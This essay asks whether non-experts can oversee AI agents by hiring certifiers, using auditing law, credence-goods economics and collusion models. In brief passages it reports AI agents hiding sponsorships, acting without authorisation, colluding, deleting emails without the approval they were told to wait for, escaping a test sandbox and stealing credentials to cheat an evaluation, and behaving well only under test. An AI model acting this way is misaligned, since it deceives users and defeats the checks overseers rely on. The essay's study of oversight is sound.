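# Can non-experts oversee capable AI agents by hiring gatekeepers?

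## What it means to hire a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a third party that checks someone's work or claims and can block or hinder misconduct by withholding approval. The auditor is the standard example. A listed company in the United States cannot issue its annual report until an outside accountant has signed off the accounts, and shareholders who cannot check the accounts themselves rely on that signature. Legal scholars took up the idea in the 1980s. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but did not primarily commit or benefit from.

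The people who rely on a gatekeeper are principals. A principal is a person or body that has someone else, the agent, do work on its behalf and that bears the loss if the work is bad. Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that American common law recognises an agency relationship only where both sides consent and the agent acts under the principal's control, while economists see a principal-agent problem wherever one party delegates to another whose behaviour may diverge from the first party's goals. The economic sense is broad enough to include software. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, with little step-by-step instruction.

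Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent approve payments to its suppliers. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, then releases the money or holds it back. Nobody on the hospital's board can tell whether the agent does this well, which makes the hospital a non-expert principal. The developer, the company that built and sold the agent, gives the board a certifier's report concluding that the agent is safe for the job. The board relies on the report. The developer chose and paid the certifier, so this is an auditee-pays arrangement. Demand for certificates of this general kind could be high in government and in regulated areas such as health, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

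### Work that its buyer cannot judge

The hospital may not be able to tell from experience whether the agent works. A buyer can judge a coat in the shop and a restaurant after one dinner, but in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni described goods whose quality buyers can't judge either before or after buying them. Economists call these credence goods because the buyer has to take their quality on trust.

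The textbook example is car repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that an owner whose car runs again knows only that the fault is gone. A cheaper repair might have worked, and the mechanic may never have fitted the part on the bill. They call it undertreatment when the expert does too little to fix the problem, overtreatment when the expert does more than it needs, and overcharging when the bill covers work that nobody did. Economists define credence goods in two ways, as Dulleck et al. note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). Some mean goods whose buyers do not know what they need but can feel the benefit of what they get. Others mean goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Payment approval fits the second definition better, because the hospital knows what it wants.

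Researchers can measure how often experts recommend unnecessary treatment when they know in advance what the patient needs, which an ordinary patient doesn't know. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists. Fifty of them (27.8%) recommended treatment.

The hospital is in the ordinary patient's position. After a year it can see that suppliers got their money and kept delivering, but a duplicate invoice that the agent paid looks like any other line in the ledger. Logs show which payments the agent approved, but not whether it should have approved them. More generally, Kolt thinks goals that are hard to turn into a performance measure before deployment are likely to be hard to measure afterwards too. Even if the hospital's treasurer spots a bad payment, the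 hospital may be unable to prove what happened to a court or a regulator. LaCroix (2026) lists this problem as non-verifiability in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*.

A credence good does not always call for a gatekeeper. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, prices alone keep experts honest if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. A customer who gets a diagnosis must in effect be committed to having the same expert do the repair. And customers must be able either to verify which service they received or to hold the expert liable for doing too little. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out differences in skill. They assume experts are competent but may cheat, while a buyer of an AI agent also has to worry about incompetence.

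Consumers of credence goods generally trust an independent third party more than the producer's own claims, as Cathy Wessells wrote in a passage that *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes. But the third party's check is also a credence good. Christensen et al. (2016) asked auditors and investors what makes a good audit, and found that investors' definitions focused more than auditors' on what goes into the work. The two groups agreed that the most readily available sign of a bad audit may be a restatement, which is a company's later correction of its published accounts. By the time a restatement appears, investors have already acted on the original accounts. Some gatekeepers also skip the check. TRUSTe, a firm that certified the privacy policies of websites, often did nothing to verify them, according to a 2014 study that *Infrastructure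 for AI Agents* cites. A principal who hires a gatekeeper still relies on work they cannot judge, so hiring one is worthwhile only if the gatekeeper is easier to trust than the agent.

### How three professions sell their approval

Scholars have not settled on who counts as a gatekeeper. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, treats the auditor as the standard example and notes that others have added rating agencies, securities lawyers, investment banks and even independent directors. Three of these professions are the closest models for a certifier of AI.

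| | What it checks | Who hires and pays | Who relies on it | What it can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor | Whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors big enough to matter to a reader | The company pays; at US listed companies a committee of independent directors does the hiring | Shareholders, lenders, regulators | The annual report |
| Credit rating agency | How likely a borrower is to repay its debt | Usually the borrower; some agencies charge subscribers instead | Bond investors, and banks whose capital rules refer to ratings | Sales to investors who may hold only rated bonds |
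| Law firm | Whether a transaction or a disclosure document meets legal requirements | The client, who normally wants the deal to close | The other side of the deal, lenders, investment banks | The closing, if the contract calls for a legal opinion |

In most of these arrangements, the inspected party pays the gatekeeper. For ratings, this is called the issuer-pays model. Hamilton (2011), summarising a report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), contrasts it with the subscriber-pay model, in which the readers of ratings pay for access. Reformers have changed who manages the relationship more than who funds it. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the board's audit committee control of the auditor and barred auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit. Langenbucher notes that the issuer-pays model survived the 2008 financial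 crisis essentially unchanged.

Gatekeepers also differ in how easily they can be bypassed. A listed company cannot lawfully go without an audit, although it can look for a new auditor. A borrower can sell an unrated bond if it accepts a worse price and fewer buyers, and a client whose law firm refuses an opinion can try another firm.

Auditors and rating agencies have their own supervisors. In the United States, a public board oversees auditors, and the SEC must examine registered rating agencies every year and publish a summary of its findings (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*). AI certifiers vary more. Langenbucher sorts them into established audit and law firms, specialist start-ups with little public oversight and no long reputation to lose, and bodies that work under public accreditation. A hospital board that receives a certificate may not know that certifiers differ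 in these ways.

### The agent and the company behind it

A certifier of AI has to watch both the agent and its developer. The agent may make mistakes or deceive, and the developer is a company with money, lawyers and a commercial interest in a clean report.

The developer may still influence the agent after the hospital has bought it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers are the shadow principals of their agents, because they exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" on what an agent does while it supposedly acts for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase for a wider group that includes platform providers and advertisers. Lee argues that existing agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with a shadow principal, and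 she would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

Her adjectives are also useful to a certifier. If the developer's influence is persistent, the developer can change the agent after the certifier has signed, and if it is obscured, the hospital will not notice. Because the influence is incomplete, even a developer acting in good faith can produce an agent that does things the developer never intended. A certifier therefore needs to both vet the developer and test the agent.

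There is evidence that language models can be steered to serve commercial interests. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) reports on a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. The hospital's agent could similarly clear invoices faster for suppliers who use the developer's payment service. A certifier who tested only for mistakes would pass that agent. The developer might not tell the hospital about the conflict of interest, since *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) finds no requirement or standard mechanism for disclosing such conflicts.

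The developer is also more likely than an AI agent to capture a gatekeeper, meaning to give it reasons of money, career or loyalty not to look for a problem or not to report it. The developer picks the certifier, pays it, decides what it may see, and can promise it next year's work or threaten to sue it. An AI agent can do little of this. Cheong and colleagues observe that AI agents have no assets, reputation or freedom at stake, and conclude that liability cannot deter them. Without assets, an agent also has nothing of its own with which to pay a checker. The exception is a checker that is itself an AI system, which another agent might win over without money. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 cases, and Genasci Smith and colleagues list malicious collaboration between agents among these actions.

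Being outmatched is a separate problem, and both the developer and the agent can outmatch the certifier. The developer knows how it trained the model and which hidden instructions the model runs under, while the certifier knows only what the developer shows it. The agent may be better than the certifier at the task, or at getting around the test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. A high score obtained by cheating is worse than no score if the evaluator doesn't notice the cheating.

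### Gates before release, before deployment and before action

A gatekeeper can work at several points between the developer's laboratory and the hospital's bank account, and a different non-expert relies on it at each point.

Before a developer releases a model or product, the non-expert is the legislator, who has to decide for the public what may go on the market but cannot interpret the test results without help. The EU's AI Act extends an older system to AI in certain products, including medical devices. Under this system, an independent body assesses whether the product complies with the law before it is sold. Legislators can also regulate developers without a private gatekeeper. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers of the most capable models to have safety protocols, and a state oversight office and the attorney general enforce it.

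Before an organisation deploys an agent, the non-expert who hires the gatekeeper is the organisation's board, and no statute need be involved. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) takes its model from SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies handle customer data, which spread because large buyers began to demand independent attestation from their vendors. Such certification is limited, however, to a defined set of tasks and conditions, as *ForgeSystem* (2026), a design for production with AI agents, makes explicit. If the certifier tested the payments agent on tidy invoices with a £5,000 limit, its report is little help to a hospital that has lifted the limit and takes invoices as scanned faxes.

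The last gate comes before a single action, and the non-expert is the customer, here the accounts clerk with an "approve" button. Some agents ask for the user's consent before each step and others run whole workflows alone; Genasci Smith and colleagues stress that this is a design choice. A clerk who sees hundreds of payments a day will not examine each one, so the hospital might hire a service, human or automated, to countersign. That service is a gate only if the agent cannot make a payment without its signature. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them anyway because it still had the means to do so. A bank that refuses to move money without a second signature would stop a payment agent that ignored a similar instruction.

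Gates placed early protect everyone who uses the model, but the people who staff them know the least about how any one customer will use it. Someone who countersigns a payment knows what that payment is but may have only seconds to decide.

### Captured or outmatched

A clean report on a bad agent can come about in two ways. A captured gatekeeper could detect the problem but has reason not to look for it or report it. An outmatched gatekeeper would report the problem willingly but lacks the skill, access or time to find it. The distinction follows an old one in accounting. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, give a widely cited definition from 1981, in which Linda DeAngelo took audit quality to be the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Written out for the certifier:

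P(hospital hears of a flaw) = P(certifier finds it) × P(certifier reports it, having found it)

Because the terms multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for the other. If a certifier would find nine flaws in ten but reports only half of what it finds, the hospital hears about 45% of the flaws. If a certifier reports everything but finds only one flaw in ten, the hospital hears about 10%, and reforming the certifier's fees would help only if the money also bought skill or access.

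In the hospital, a captured certifier might notice that the agent will pay an invoice whose bank details changed the day before, but file this under "minor observations" because the developer has ten more products to certify. An outmatched certifier would never run that test, or would run it and miss a trick that a dishonest supplier later finds. The trick can be simple. In one case that Cheong and colleagues describe, AI agents gave away 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone who was not their owner said the request was urgent.

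The board cannot tell from the document whether the certifier was captured or outmatched, so it doesn't know which remedy to ask for. A captured certifier needs to be paid by someone else or to have more reason to fear exposure, while an outmatched one needs better people, deeper access or more time. Capture can also look like being outmatched. A developer that gives a certifier only two weeks and a restricted login doesn't need to ask it to overlook anything, and a certifier that wants the next contract may accept those terms without complaint.

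## Why reputation and legal liability should keep gatekeepers honest

A certifier that would lose more by hiding a flaw than by reporting it has no reason to let itself be captured. It could lose clients once its certificates are worthless, or a court could make it pay for harm it could have prevented. Legal scholars have debated since the 1980s whether the fear of losing clients is enough and, if it isn't, how heavy the liability should be.

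### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman treated gatekeeper liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers directly. It works by enlisting their business contacts as "de facto cops on the beat", and like any policing it costs money and may not work. He therefore proposed four conditions for imposing it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
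- Gatekeepers lack adequate private reasons to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

In the hospital's case, the misconduct would be selling a payments agent that the developer knows, or ought to know, will pay fraudulent invoices. The developer has assets, so the threat of a lawsuit can deter it, but only if it expects someone to notice the losses. If the agent empties the hospital's account overnight, the hospital will sue the developer, and making the certifier liable adds little deterrence. If the agent pays a few duplicate invoices a month, nobody may ever sue. The case for making the certifier liable is therefore strongest where losses are hard to see, but even there it is hard to prove. Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*,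 points out that gatekeeper liability has to deter wrongdoing at lower cost than direct liability would, and he doubts that anyone can show this to the satisfaction of a wary policymaker.

It is even more doubtful that the certifier will reliably stop the misconduct. A developer that fails with one certifier can try another. *The New Gatekeepers* gives the example of Facebook, which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered to hire an outside auditor of its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could then hire a different auditor. The hospital might not even hear of a refusal. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) distinguishes gatekeepers, who withhold their support and generally keep the reasons confidential, from whistleblowers, who tell the authorities or the public.

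The certifier may also be unable to find the problem. Managers at Aurora Foods, an American food company, allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and keeping a second set of books. Partnoy says in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* that this fraud would have been very costly for any gatekeeper to uncover, so spending money to look for it, or to argue afterwards about who should have found it, would have done society little good. A certifier would be in the same position with an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test.

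The effort needed to detect a flaw depends on the flaw. Checking whether the agent pays an invoice whose bank details changed yesterday might take an afternoon. Looking for every trick that a dishonest supplier might one day invent would never end, and no legal rule can change that. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, which here include careful developers that pay for extra tests and hospitals that wait for those tests to finish.

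He also distinguished gatekeepers who act as bouncers, turning people away on simple grounds, from those who act as chaperones, knowing the client well and watching it over time. A certifier who tests the agent once and issues a report is close to a bouncer. The hospital would be better off with a chaperone, because the developer can change the agent after the sale. But a chaperone has a long relationship with the developer and more fees to lose by annoying it.

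That leaves the question of whether certifiers already have adequate private reasons to be strict. If they do, liability is unnecessary.

### Reputation as a bond

Reputation is usually said to keep gatekeepers honest because they have many clients. A gatekeeper with many clients earns little from any one of them, and it could lose them all if the public learned that it had approved something bad. The future business at risk is its reputational capital, which works like a bond, a sum that the gatekeeper forfeits if its word proves false. The idea is much older than certification. Adam Smith, whom Partnoy cites, observed that people who trade repeatedly with their neighbours have too much to lose by cheating them, while people who deal with strangers are more inclined to cheat.

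In *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, Choi argues that in many situations contracts alone should give certifiers adequate incentives to screen products accurately and tell buyers what they found, although he accepts that markets may fail.

But the developer also has a reputation. If fear of losing it kept the developer honest, the hospital would not need a certifier. Partnoy finds it odd that scholars who reject the argument that reputation keeps issuers of securities honest accept the same argument for the issuers' gatekeepers. A certifier could have more to lose, though, because it may have more clients and stay in business longer than any one developer. In a later article, *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) describes reputation as one asset among many, which a rational gatekeeper will run down whenever doing so is more profitable than preserving it.

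### When leniency pays

Suppose the certifier has 50 clients, each paying $200,000 a year, and discovers that one client's agent is unsafe. If it refuses a certificate, the client leaves. If it is lenient, it keeps the client for five more years and earns $1 million. But if the leniency comes to light, every client leaves, and the certifier loses five years of all its revenue, or $50 million. Leniency pays when

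$1 million > (chance of exposure) × $50 million

which means whenever the chance of exposure is below 2%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a general rule. If the gain and the loss cover the same number of years, the threshold equals the client's share of the certifier's revenue.

| The certifier's situation | Gain from leniency | Loss on exposure | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
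| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 equal clients | $1 million | $50 million | 2% |
| Same total revenue, but this client supplies a fifth of it | $10 million | $50 million | 20% |
| Start-up with four equal clients | $1 million | $4 million | 25% |
| 50 equal clients, but exposure costs only one year's revenue | $1 million | $10 million | 10% |

Even the certifier with 50 equal clients can be trusted only if exposure is reasonably likely. Langenbucher notes that for many kinds of gatekeeper, the market cannot reliably observe failure even afterwards. The hospital's unnoticed duplicate payments are an example. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the certifier's expected loss from a damaged reputation is only $500,000, half of what it gains by being lenient.

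The problem is much worse when one client dominates. A developer that supplies a fifth of the certifier's revenue pays $2 million a year, and the certifier profits from pleasing it unless the chance of exposure is at least 20%. The certification fee may be a small part of what the developer pays. An audit firm that charges a developer $200,000 for certification and $1.8 million for consulting could lose the full $2 million by displeasing it.

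The firm's incentives may also differ from those of the person who signs. Suppose a partner's whole career rests on four equal accounts, one of which is the developer's. If exposure would cost her only those four accounts, she gains from leniency whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%, even though the firm as a whole should be strict above 2%. Langenbucher reports that large audit firms partly address this because partners who share income and liability have reason to watch one another. This fails for anyone who expects to leave before the trouble comes out.

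In a boom, buyers may care less about who certified an agent. If every hospital is rushing to install agents, a certifier might lose one year's business after a scandal instead of five, and the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. Regulation can have the same effect. Partnoy uses the term "regulatory licences" for the valuable rights a gatekeeper gains when the law requires its approval. If developers must get a certificate from one of a few accredited bodies, they may keep using a discredited one.

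### How much liability would it take?

Liability can add the deterrence that reputation lacks. At a 1% chance of exposure, leniency pays for the certifier with 50 equal clients unless it expects exposure to cost it at least $100 million. The damage to its reputation would cost it $50 million, so damages have to supply the other $50 million. For the client that provides a fifth of revenue, damages would have to reach $950 million, or 95 years of the certifier's entire revenue. If only half of all exposures lead to a payment, the required damages double in both cases. The certifier could not pay such sums, and damages beyond what a firm owns do not deter it any further.

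Scholars also disagree about whether a gatekeeper should pay damages only when it was careless. Under negligence, the hospital must show that the certifier failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the certifier pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

Liability for negligence can be hard to predict, as a scandal over breast implants shows. The French manufacturer PIP used industrial silicone in its implants, and TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP had appointed, carried out the assessments that allowed PIP to sell them. A patient argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have uncovered the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine individual implants or review business records, and it left damages to national law. As Langenbucher recounts, the German courts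 then cleared TÜV Rheinland, while the French courts held it liable for the same conduct. A certifier of payment agents would face the same uncertainty about whether reasonable care includes, for example, reading the developer's internal bug reports.

Strict liability would spare courts that inquiry, but legislators have been reluctant to adopt it. Neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to outside investors, even after the Enron and Wirecard frauds. Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge, voiced the classic worry in 1931 when he warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". One obstacle to claims by the client itself is *in pari delicto*, the doctrine that a party to wrongdoing cannot recover from another party to it. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira call on courts to rethink the doctrine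 because it blocks claims of negligence and breach of contract against gatekeepers.

In 2001, Partnoy proposed keeping strict liability but limiting the amount. Whenever a company paid damages for securities fraud, its gatekeeper would pay a percentage they had agreed and published in advance. His example is 10%, with a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%, or the gatekeeper's fee. The gatekeeper could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Partnoy thinks the existing defences lead gatekeepers to spend money on looking diligent, and everyone to spend more on arguing about it in court.

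John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, would instead make the gatekeeper an insurer of its own certificate, with liability capped at a multiple, for example ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. The law would set the amount because, according to Partnoy, Coffee does not trust the parties to choose it. Coffee argues that the four big audit firms would have little reason to compete by offering more than the minimum, that investors in a bubble would ignore the percentage, and that managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little at stake because it would be easier to talk into risky practices. Partnoy replies that investors can use a single published number more easily than pages of footnotes. He takes the point about managers more seriously, and it is his main reason for wanting a legal minimum.

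Neither proposal would do much for the hospital if exposure is only 1% likely. For a client that pays $200,000 a year, Coffee's tenfold cap is $2 million, which lowers the threshold from 2% to about 1.9%. The cap is more useful against a dominant client because it grows with the fee. For the client that supplies a fifth of revenue, it is $20 million, and the threshold falls from 20% to about 14%. Under Partnoy's scheme at 10%, the certifier would owe the necessary $50 million only if the developer paid out $500 million. A payments agent that fails at one hospital will not cause losses on that scale, though one that fails the same way at several hundred might. Both men, however, were writing about listed companies, where frauds are larger and a collapsing share price tends to expose them.

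### Who bears the cost

Liability also affects clients who have done nothing wrong. Hamdani (2003) argues in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers will raise their fees to cover the damages they expect to pay, and that the higher fees may drive out only law-abiding clients.

Suppose five of the 50 clients each sell a dangerous agent that will cost the certifier $2 million in damages. If the certifier cannot tell which five, it has to spread the $10 million over all 50 clients, and the fee doubles to $400,000. A developer that knows its agent is dangerous will still pay, because the certificate shifts part of the cost of failure to others. A careful developer gets no such benefit and may give up on certification. If 20 careful developers leave, the fee for the remaining 30 clients rises to about $533,000, which may drive out more. By Langenbucher's account, Hamdani considers three possible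 results: the honest clients leave and the wrongdoers stay, the whole market unravels, or little changes.

Hamdani also recognises that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor. If a $50,000 test would identify the dangerous agents, testing all 50 would cost $2.5 million, much less than the $10 million in damages. A certifier that can run such a test will do so, and careful developers will pay only a little more. An outmatched certifier has no such test, so it can only raise everyone's fee to cover the damages it expects. The same law could therefore improve the market for AI certificates where certifiers can identify dangerous agents and ruin it where they can't.

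Sometimes no single gatekeeper has enough information to recognise a problem. The developer's lawyers may have seen a complaint about a payment to the wrong account, while the certifier has noticed that the agent accepts new bank details without a check. Each might dismiss what it knows as trivial. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticises earlier theory for assuming either that only one gatekeeper acts on a deal or that each of several could stop a fraud alone. He compares gatekeepers to joint tortfeasors, people who together cause one harm and can share liability for it. He proposes reforms that would compel gatekeepers to cooperate.

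In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch considers another remedy, which Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels adapted from the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to report any suspicion to a regulator and would receive immunity in return. If the immunity is broad, a gatekeeper can stop checking once it has filed a report, but if it is narrow, the report may serve as evidence that the gatekeeper saw warning signs and should have looked harder. Tuch still supports the plan and would extend it so that gatekeepers on the same deal share their suspicions with each other.

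Cunningham objects to relying so heavily on threats. He argues that auditors have long refused to take responsibility for detecting fraud because showing they can do it would make them liable when they fail. An AI certifier with the same fear would promise as little as possible. Cunningham proposes rewarding gatekeepers that do their job well, citing psychological evidence that positive incentives may change behaviour more than threats do.

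Judging by the certifier's figures, rewards seem to have another advantage. At a 1% chance of exposure, the certifier is $500,000 better off being lenient. Damages of $50 million would close that gap, but so would a $500,000 reward for reporting a flaw that others then confirm. The reward can be a hundredth of the size because the certifier receives it whenever it reports a real flaw, but pays damages only in the rare case that someone finds out. Someone other than the developer would still have to fund the rewards, and someone competent would have to confirm each flaw to keep certifiers from padding their reports with trivial findings. The reward would also have to rise to $9.5 million for the client that supplies a fifth of the certifier's revenue.

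### Should AI gatekeepers face strict liability?

Langenbucher argues that legislators should not extend strict liability from finance to AI. Auditors work with concepts whose meaning is fairly settled, such as materiality, while AI researchers still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. AI laws are new and vague, so lawsuits would be hard to predict and insurance expensive. Start-up certifiers with no reputation to lose may rationally win business by issuing overly positive certificates. The public also tends to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, even though the certifier may have had a narrow mandate and limited access to the model. Langenbucher expects strict liability to make certifiers monitor excessively and inefficiently. She would rely instead on transparency and on rules about how gatekeepers are run.

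Several of these facts also weaken reputation, so they are awkward grounds for rejecting liability. A start-up certifier with few clients has the weakest reason to be strict, so it most needs something other than reputation to discipline it. Buyers who cannot tell what a certificate covers will struggle to punish a certifier for issuing a bad one. Langenbucher does not claim that reputation would be enough for such firms, but a legislator who accepted her premises could reasonably conclude that the firms need more liability.

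The reply is strongest on unsettled standards. If nobody knows what a careful AI audit looks like, negligence is harder to apply than strict liability, because a court has to decide whether the auditor was careful. Partnoy and Coffee favour strict liability partly because disputes over fault are costly. A court still has to decide what counts as harm, which is easier for some kinds of certificate than others. Judges could disagree for years about whether a hiring tool was unfair, but they would have much less trouble deciding whether a payments agent sent the hospital's money to a fraudster.

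The reply is weaker where the certifier has few assets. A start-up that can lose only $4 million of future business probably has little in the bank either, and it can close when the claims arrive. Compulsory insurance would help the hospital recover its money, but it would make certifiers more careful only if insurers could recognise the careless ones and charge them more. The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies, the certifiers that work under public accreditation, to carry insurance. Langenbucher thinks this insurance is more likely to cover claims by the developer than claims by third parties such as the hospital.

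Legislators could deal with excessive public expectations by limiting liability to what the certificate covers. Partnoy's scheme has a similar limit, since lawyers would generally not be liable for errors in the audited accounts. But certifiers might then write certificates too narrow to be of much use, and Partnoy himself describes law firms' opinions as extraordinarily narrow. Langenbucher's prediction of excessive monitoring rests on theory, because hardly anyone has even proposed strict liability for AI gatekeepers. Some clients might also welcome excess monitoring, such as a hospital whose certifier had skipped the test for changed bank details.

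Her argument is most persuasive when the certifier has no way to detect the flaw. Liability can make a certifier report what it finds, and search harder if more money would buy better staff or deeper access. But if the developer will not grant that access, or nobody yet knows how to detect the flaw, a strictly liable certifier can only refuse the job or charge for the risk. A refusal would give the hospital some warning, but only if the hospital heard of it and no less scrupulous certifier took the work. Capped strict liability backed by insurance looks defensible for a narrow certificate against a measurable loss, such as payments to the wrong account, but Langenbucher's objections are hard to answer when the certificate is a general finding that an agent is "safe".

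## Formal models of collusion and rating inflation

The calculations so far measured a certifier's temptation by the fees it would lose. A developer with more at stake can offer more than the certifier's fees, or it can approach several certifiers and use the most favourable one. Economists have modelled the first problem as collusion and the second as ratings shopping.

### A principal, a supervisor and an agent

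In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) modeled collusion by adding a supervisor, who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In the hospital's case, the supervisor is the certifier and the agent is the developer, whose work needs checking.

His example is a factory. A worker makes pieces, and fewer of them are faulty if he works harder. The owner can see that the pieces arrived, but not how good they are or how hard the worker tried. A production engineer takes a sample, counts the faulty pieces and reports a number.

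Suppose first that the worker cannot secretly pay the engineer. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage regardless of what the report says. The engineer gains nothing by lying, so the owner can dock the worker's pay for each fault as if she had counted the faults herself. The information costs her only the wage that keeps the engineer from taking another job.

Now suppose secret payments are possible. The worker saves money when the engineer reports fewer faults, and he can share the saving with her. Her fixed wage gives her no reason to refuse. Tying the engineer's pay to the report doesn't help. If the owner pays more for reports of few faults, the engineer will report few. If the owner pays more for reports of many, the worker and the engineer do best by producing faulty pieces and splitting the reward. The owner learns nothing however much she pays, so she should not hire an engineer.

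The second scheme shows a risk of rewarding certifiers for the flaws they report. A developer that secretly shared in the reward could leave easy-to-find flaws in its product for the certifier to report.

Tirole calls the factory an extreme case. If the owner later sees some sign of quality, such as customers returning pieces, she can tie the engineer's pay to it, which makes the engineer useful again. But the hospital is close to the extreme case because it seldom learns which payments were wrong.

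Secret payments are rarely made in cash, because a cash payment is evidence of collusion. Tirole gives the example of defence contractors who hire the civil servants they used to deal with. Everyone can see the job offer, but the contractor can say it hired the person for their talent. No court will enforce such a bargain, so it depends on the two sides expecting to deal with each other again. Tirole therefore sees an advantage in short relationships, which he thinks partly explains the use of consulting firms and mobile civil servants. His argument counts against the long-serving certifier that Kraakman would call a chaperone.

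Tirole also expects organisations to replace judgement with rigid rules, because checking whether someone followed a rule is fairly easy. A certifier that must run a fixed list of tests and publish every result has little leniency to sell. But a developer that knows the list can train its agent to pass it, so a rule that prevents capture may make the certifier easier to fool.

### The price of a damaging report

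In 1992 Tirole published a version of the model in which secret payments lose some of their value on the way. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, restates it. Suppose that the developer will lose $100,000 if the certifier reports a flaw, and that 20% of any favour is lost because the parties have to disguise it. The developer would give up to $100,000 for silence, of which $80,000 would reach the certifier. The principal must therefore pay at least $80,000 for the damaging report:

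minimum reward = share of a favour that reaches the supervisor × what the agent would lose

The certifier's normal pay does not appear in the formula, so if the developer stands to lose $10 million, the reward has to be $8 million whether the certifier usually charges $200,000 or $2 million. The $500,000 reward calculated earlier for a certifier with 50 clients would only make up for lost fees, and this developer could easily outbid it.

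The principal pays only when a damaging report arrives. If one product in 20 has such a flaw and the certifier always finds it, the $8 million reward costs an average of $400,000 per product. Rules that make favours harder to deliver, such as a ban on developers hiring the certifier's staff, reduce the cost. If only 30% of a favour's value reaches the certifier, a reward of $3 million is enough.

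In Tirole's model, the agent knows its costs, but the principal does not. An agent with low costs can pretend they are high and collect an extra $100,000 from the principal. A supervisor can expose this, but the agent would secretly pay up to $100,000 to prevent a truthful report. If $20,000 of that payment is lost on the way, the supervisor receives $80,000, so the principal must pay the supervisor $80,000 to report truthfully. The report saves the principal $100,000, so the supervisor is worth $20,000. If secret payments lost nothing, the principal would have to pay the supervisor the full $100,000 and would gain nothing from the report.

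The principal is in a better position when the issue is safety, because the harm from a bad product can be much larger than the developer's gain from selling it. If a flaw would cost hospitals $50 million in total, an $8 million reward for revealing it is worth paying. But no single hospital would pay that much to protect the others, so the money would have to come from a regulator, an insurer or a group of buyers.

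### Evidence that the supervisor can hide but not forge

Tirole's reward works only if the certifier can't invent flaws. Economists call information "hard" if its recipient can verify it, which means the certifier can hide it but not forge it. "Soft" information can't be verified, so the certifier can claim whatever pays best.

Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort and reports hard information, meaning that the supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it. She found that the possibility of collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs in this setting, whatever kind of penalty the principal can impose on the agent.

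The result differs from Tirole's because Kessler's supervisor checks what the agent does, whereas Tirole's checks what the agent privately knows. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) helps explain why this matters. In its set-up, the supervisor finds proof that the agent worked hard, proof that it did not, or nothing. If the principal pays the agent only on proof of hard work, a lazy agent has no reason to bribe the supervisor to hide proof of its laziness, because it goes unpaid either way. A hard-working agent also goes unpaid when the supervisor finds nothing, so the payment for proof of hard work has to be large enough to compensate for that risk.

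A hospital could apply the same principle by refusing to buy an agent unless the certifier produces proof that the developer did the required safety work. It would not count "no problems found" as evidence. *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2000) finds that when evidence cannot be forged, the accuracy of the supervisor's checks matters but their frequency does not. If the supervisor can falsify evidence, checking more often also helps.

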